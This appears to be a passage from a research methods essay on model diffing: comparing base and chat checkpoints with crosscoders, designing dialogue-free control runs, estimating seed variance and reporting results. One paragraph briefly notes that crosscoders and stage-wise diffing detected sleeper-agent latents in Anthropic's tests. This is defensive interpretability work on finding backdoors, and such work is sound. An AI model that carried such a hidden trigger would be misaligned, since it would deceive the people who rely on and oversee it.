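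The method can't by itself separate exposure to chat data in mid-training from post-training. That would require a chain of dictionaries, from the stage-one checkpoint to the released base model and then to the chat model, which would also be an extension of the method. Swapping the order of text and model in the dictionary's training doesn't account for the order in which the language model learned. A concept that appears late also has to take over an existing latent, because the dictionary doesn't grow.

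*Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (Batra, Naghashyar and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar method to study how language models change when they learn to process images. The researchers matched latents across the whole dictionary to confirm that they kept their numbering after retraining, and trained other dictionaries from random initialization as a control. They also removed the directions they had found from a version of the model that had an image encoder but no instruction tuning. Such a test could show whether a latent already affects behaviour before a given training stage, and it would work just as well on a released base model.

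Crosscoders and stage-wise diffing fail in different ways. In Anthropic's tests, the crosscoder also found latents for the sleeper agent but mixed them with many unrelated differences. Stage-wise diffing gave a cleaner result, but it requires the fine-tuning data and checkpoints of the same model, and its outcome depends on the starting dictionary. One latent unrelated to the sleeper agent rotated a lot in several experiments, and Bricken and colleagues suspect that it was prone to change from the start. Olmo 3's data and checkpoints are both public, so it would be worth running both methods on it and looking first at the differences that both find.

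### Equalising exposure before the comparison

Comparing benchmark scores raises a related problem, because some models have been trained on the kinds of task in a benchmark and others haven't. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2024) proposes fine-tuning every model on the same task data before testing it. This removed most of the advantage that newer models seemed to have over older ones of similar training compute.

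A researcher could likewise fine-tune the stage-one checkpoint and the released base on the same conversations before comparing either with the chat model. This takes far less compute than repeating mid-training, but it exposes the stage-one checkpoint to chat data and so removes the difference the researcher wants to measure. The proposal was meant for questions about ability, where earlier practice can distort the comparison. Equal scores after fine-tuning would also not show that the models represent a concept in the same way.

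Equalising the checkpoints is more useful for removing differences in format. A brief round of fine-tuning could teach both checkpoints what the template tokens mean, so the remaining differences would have more to do with content. Even a few hundred conversations might bring out other abilities, so the researcher should score the latents before and after. Equalising could also make comparisons fairer between developers that added instruction data at different stages.

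### A control run without dialogue

Only a control model trained for this purpose can separate the effect of dialogue from the effects of everything else in the middle stages of training. In the full design, researchers train two models from the same stage-one checkpoint, one with the dialogue left in (the exposed arm) and one with it removed (the control arm). They then give both the same post-training. Each arm now has a base model and a chat model, and researchers can compare any two of the four.

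Suppose that the exposed base already has 600 of the 1,000 assistant concepts in the invented example, and post-training adds the other 400. The control base has none of them, and the same post-training adds 850. The usual comparison with the released base counts only 400, so it understates what this post-training can teach by 450 concepts. The remaining 150 of the 1,000 appear only in the model whose base had already trained on dialogue. You can't get the 450 or the 150 from existing checkpoints, because they don't include the control base after post-training.

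Ettinger and colleagues' paired runs, with and without instructions and thinking traces, show that the first half of this design is feasible. They also did part of the second half by fine-tuning the models from their main candidate mixes on instructions to see how well each would post-train. They report scores after this fine-tuning for three candidate mixes, but only the base model's scores for the run without instructions.

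Ai2 does not list either model for download, but the model card includes a few lines of code that print every saved version, which can be used to check for unlisted ones. If the models aren't there, a researcher would have to repeat the runs. The data and training code are public, and at the prices Ettinger and colleagues report, two runs of 100 billion tokens would cost about $14,000, not counting the long-context stage and post-training.

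The existing pair would be an imperfect control anyway. The team ran it before removing benchmark questions from the data, and they later found many of them in Flan, one of the sources that only the full mix contained. The full mix may therefore have scored higher partly because the model had already seen some of the questions. A new pair should use the cleaned data.

Tülu 3 and Flan are the obvious data to remove from the control run, but the maths data also include about 0.9 billion tokens of conversational English about solutions, and the long-context data contain dialogue, so both need changes too. Thinking traces are better removed in a separate run, because removing them together with the instructions would again leave two possible causes of any difference. Multiple-choice questions are also better removed separately, because they contain no dialogue but do teach a model to answer.

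The replacement text matters just as much, since more web pages or more maths would change the control's abilities. Rewriting each instruction and answer as ordinary prose would give a closer match, because both runs would train on the same facts. But the most practical way to rewrite millions of examples is with a chat model, and its style would then carry over into the control's training data.

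Identical post-training is straightforward with supervised fine-tuning, because both models can train on the same examples in the same order. In reinforcement learning, each model learns from its own answers, so the two soon train on different text even with the same settings. Stopping after supervised fine-tuning avoids this. If reinforcement learning matters to the question, both models could learn from one set of stored answers, as in the experiments by Mao and colleagues.

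Finally, the researcher should train one crosscoder on all four models if the hardware allows it, because latents in separate dictionaries may not correspond.

A smaller version of the experiment could follow the method Ettinger and colleagues used to test individual datasets. They trained on 5 billion tokens of the dataset mixed with 5 billion tokens of web pages, and compared the result with training on 10 billion tokens of web pages alone. At the same prices, each run would cost around $700. Because half of the text would be dialogue, far more than in any real mid-training mix, the researcher could learn which concepts dialogue can teach but not how many of them the released base model learned. Tülu 3 has only 1.6 billion tokens, so the researcher would also need to shorten the run or add other conversations.

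### How much two runs differ by chance

Two training runs on the same data give slightly different models if they start from different random seeds, so a crosscoder comparing them will find some latents that seem specific to one model. Without an estimate of how many such latents to expect, a researcher comparing the dialogue-exposed run with the control might attribute chance differences to the dialogue.

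The two mid-training runs averaged to make Olmo 3 32B give a rough idea of how much scores vary between runs. According to Ettinger and colleagues, the averaged model scored 2.9 points higher on maths than the first run and 1.6 points higher than the second, so the two runs differed by 1.3 points. In the 7-billion-parameter pair, the model trained on the mix with instructions and thinking traces scored 5.6 points higher on maths but only 1.1 points higher on code. The models differ in size, so the numbers aren't strictly comparable, but the gain on code could easily be chance.

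The two seed runs may also be available for model diffing. In Ai2's model card, *Olmo 3 1125 32B*, the names of the mid-training checkpoints include an "ingredient" as well as a step, which suggests that the separate runs are public. A crosscoder trained on the final checkpoints of the two runs would show how many latents look specific to one model even when both models were trained on the same data.

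Suppose that comparing two runs that differ only in their random seed gives 30 latents above the researcher's cut-off, and comparing the exposed and control bases gives 90. Chance would explain about 30 of the 90, but the researcher can't tell from the counts which latents make up the other 60 or so. One pair of seeds also isn't enough to measure how much the 30 would vary from pair to pair. Three runs in each arm would be better, and would cost around $42,000 for a 7-billion-parameter model.

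The dictionary also has a random seed, and it makes sense to check its effect before training a second language model, because the check takes much less compute. Bayazit and colleagues trained their crosscoders with three seeds and report averages for measures such as reconstruction quality. Those averages can be stable even if the individual latents change, so a researcher should also count how many chat-only latents reappear, with nearly the same direction, in a second dictionary. The test by Kassem and colleagues, which compares two identical copies of a model, takes even less compute, but it can't capture differences between training runs.

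### What to report

A published comparison should give enough detail for readers to work out which question it answers. The list below covers what they need.

- The exact names of the checkpoints and the training stages between them.
- The exposure record of the reference, including what is unknown.
- Whether the claim concerns post-training, all training on chat data, or what post-training would do to a clean base.
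- The type and size of the dictionary, the layer, the average number of active latents and the random seeds.
- The text the researcher ran through the models, the format of the conversations, and how the scores change with plain role labels.
- Counts at several cut-offs, for both direction lengths and scaling ratios, with latents for template tokens counted separately.
- The scaling values of the same latents at an earlier checkpoint, if one exists.
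- The results of comparing identical models, a second dictionary and, where possible, a second training run.
- How much of the difference in the models' output the latents reproduce.
- The single behaviours tested, including those where the test disagreed with the dictionary.
- For a control run, what was removed and what replaced it.

Take the claim "Chat training added 134 concepts to Gemma 2 2B", which someone could easily draw from the results of Minder and colleagues. A more careful version might read:

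We compared the released Gemma 2 2B base with its chat version at layer 13, using a BatchTopK crosscoder with 73,728 latents. For 134 latents, the base direction was at most a fifth as long as the chat direction, and about 40% of these were active mainly on template tokens. Using latent scaling, we found 301 latents with a ratio below 0.2 and 979 below 0.4. These counts describe what post-training changed in the released base. We do not know whether Google included instruction data in pretraining, and no earlier checkpoint is public, so we cannot say how much the base model had already learned from chat data.

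For Olmo 3, the researcher could replace the last sentence with the latents' scaling values at the end of stage one.
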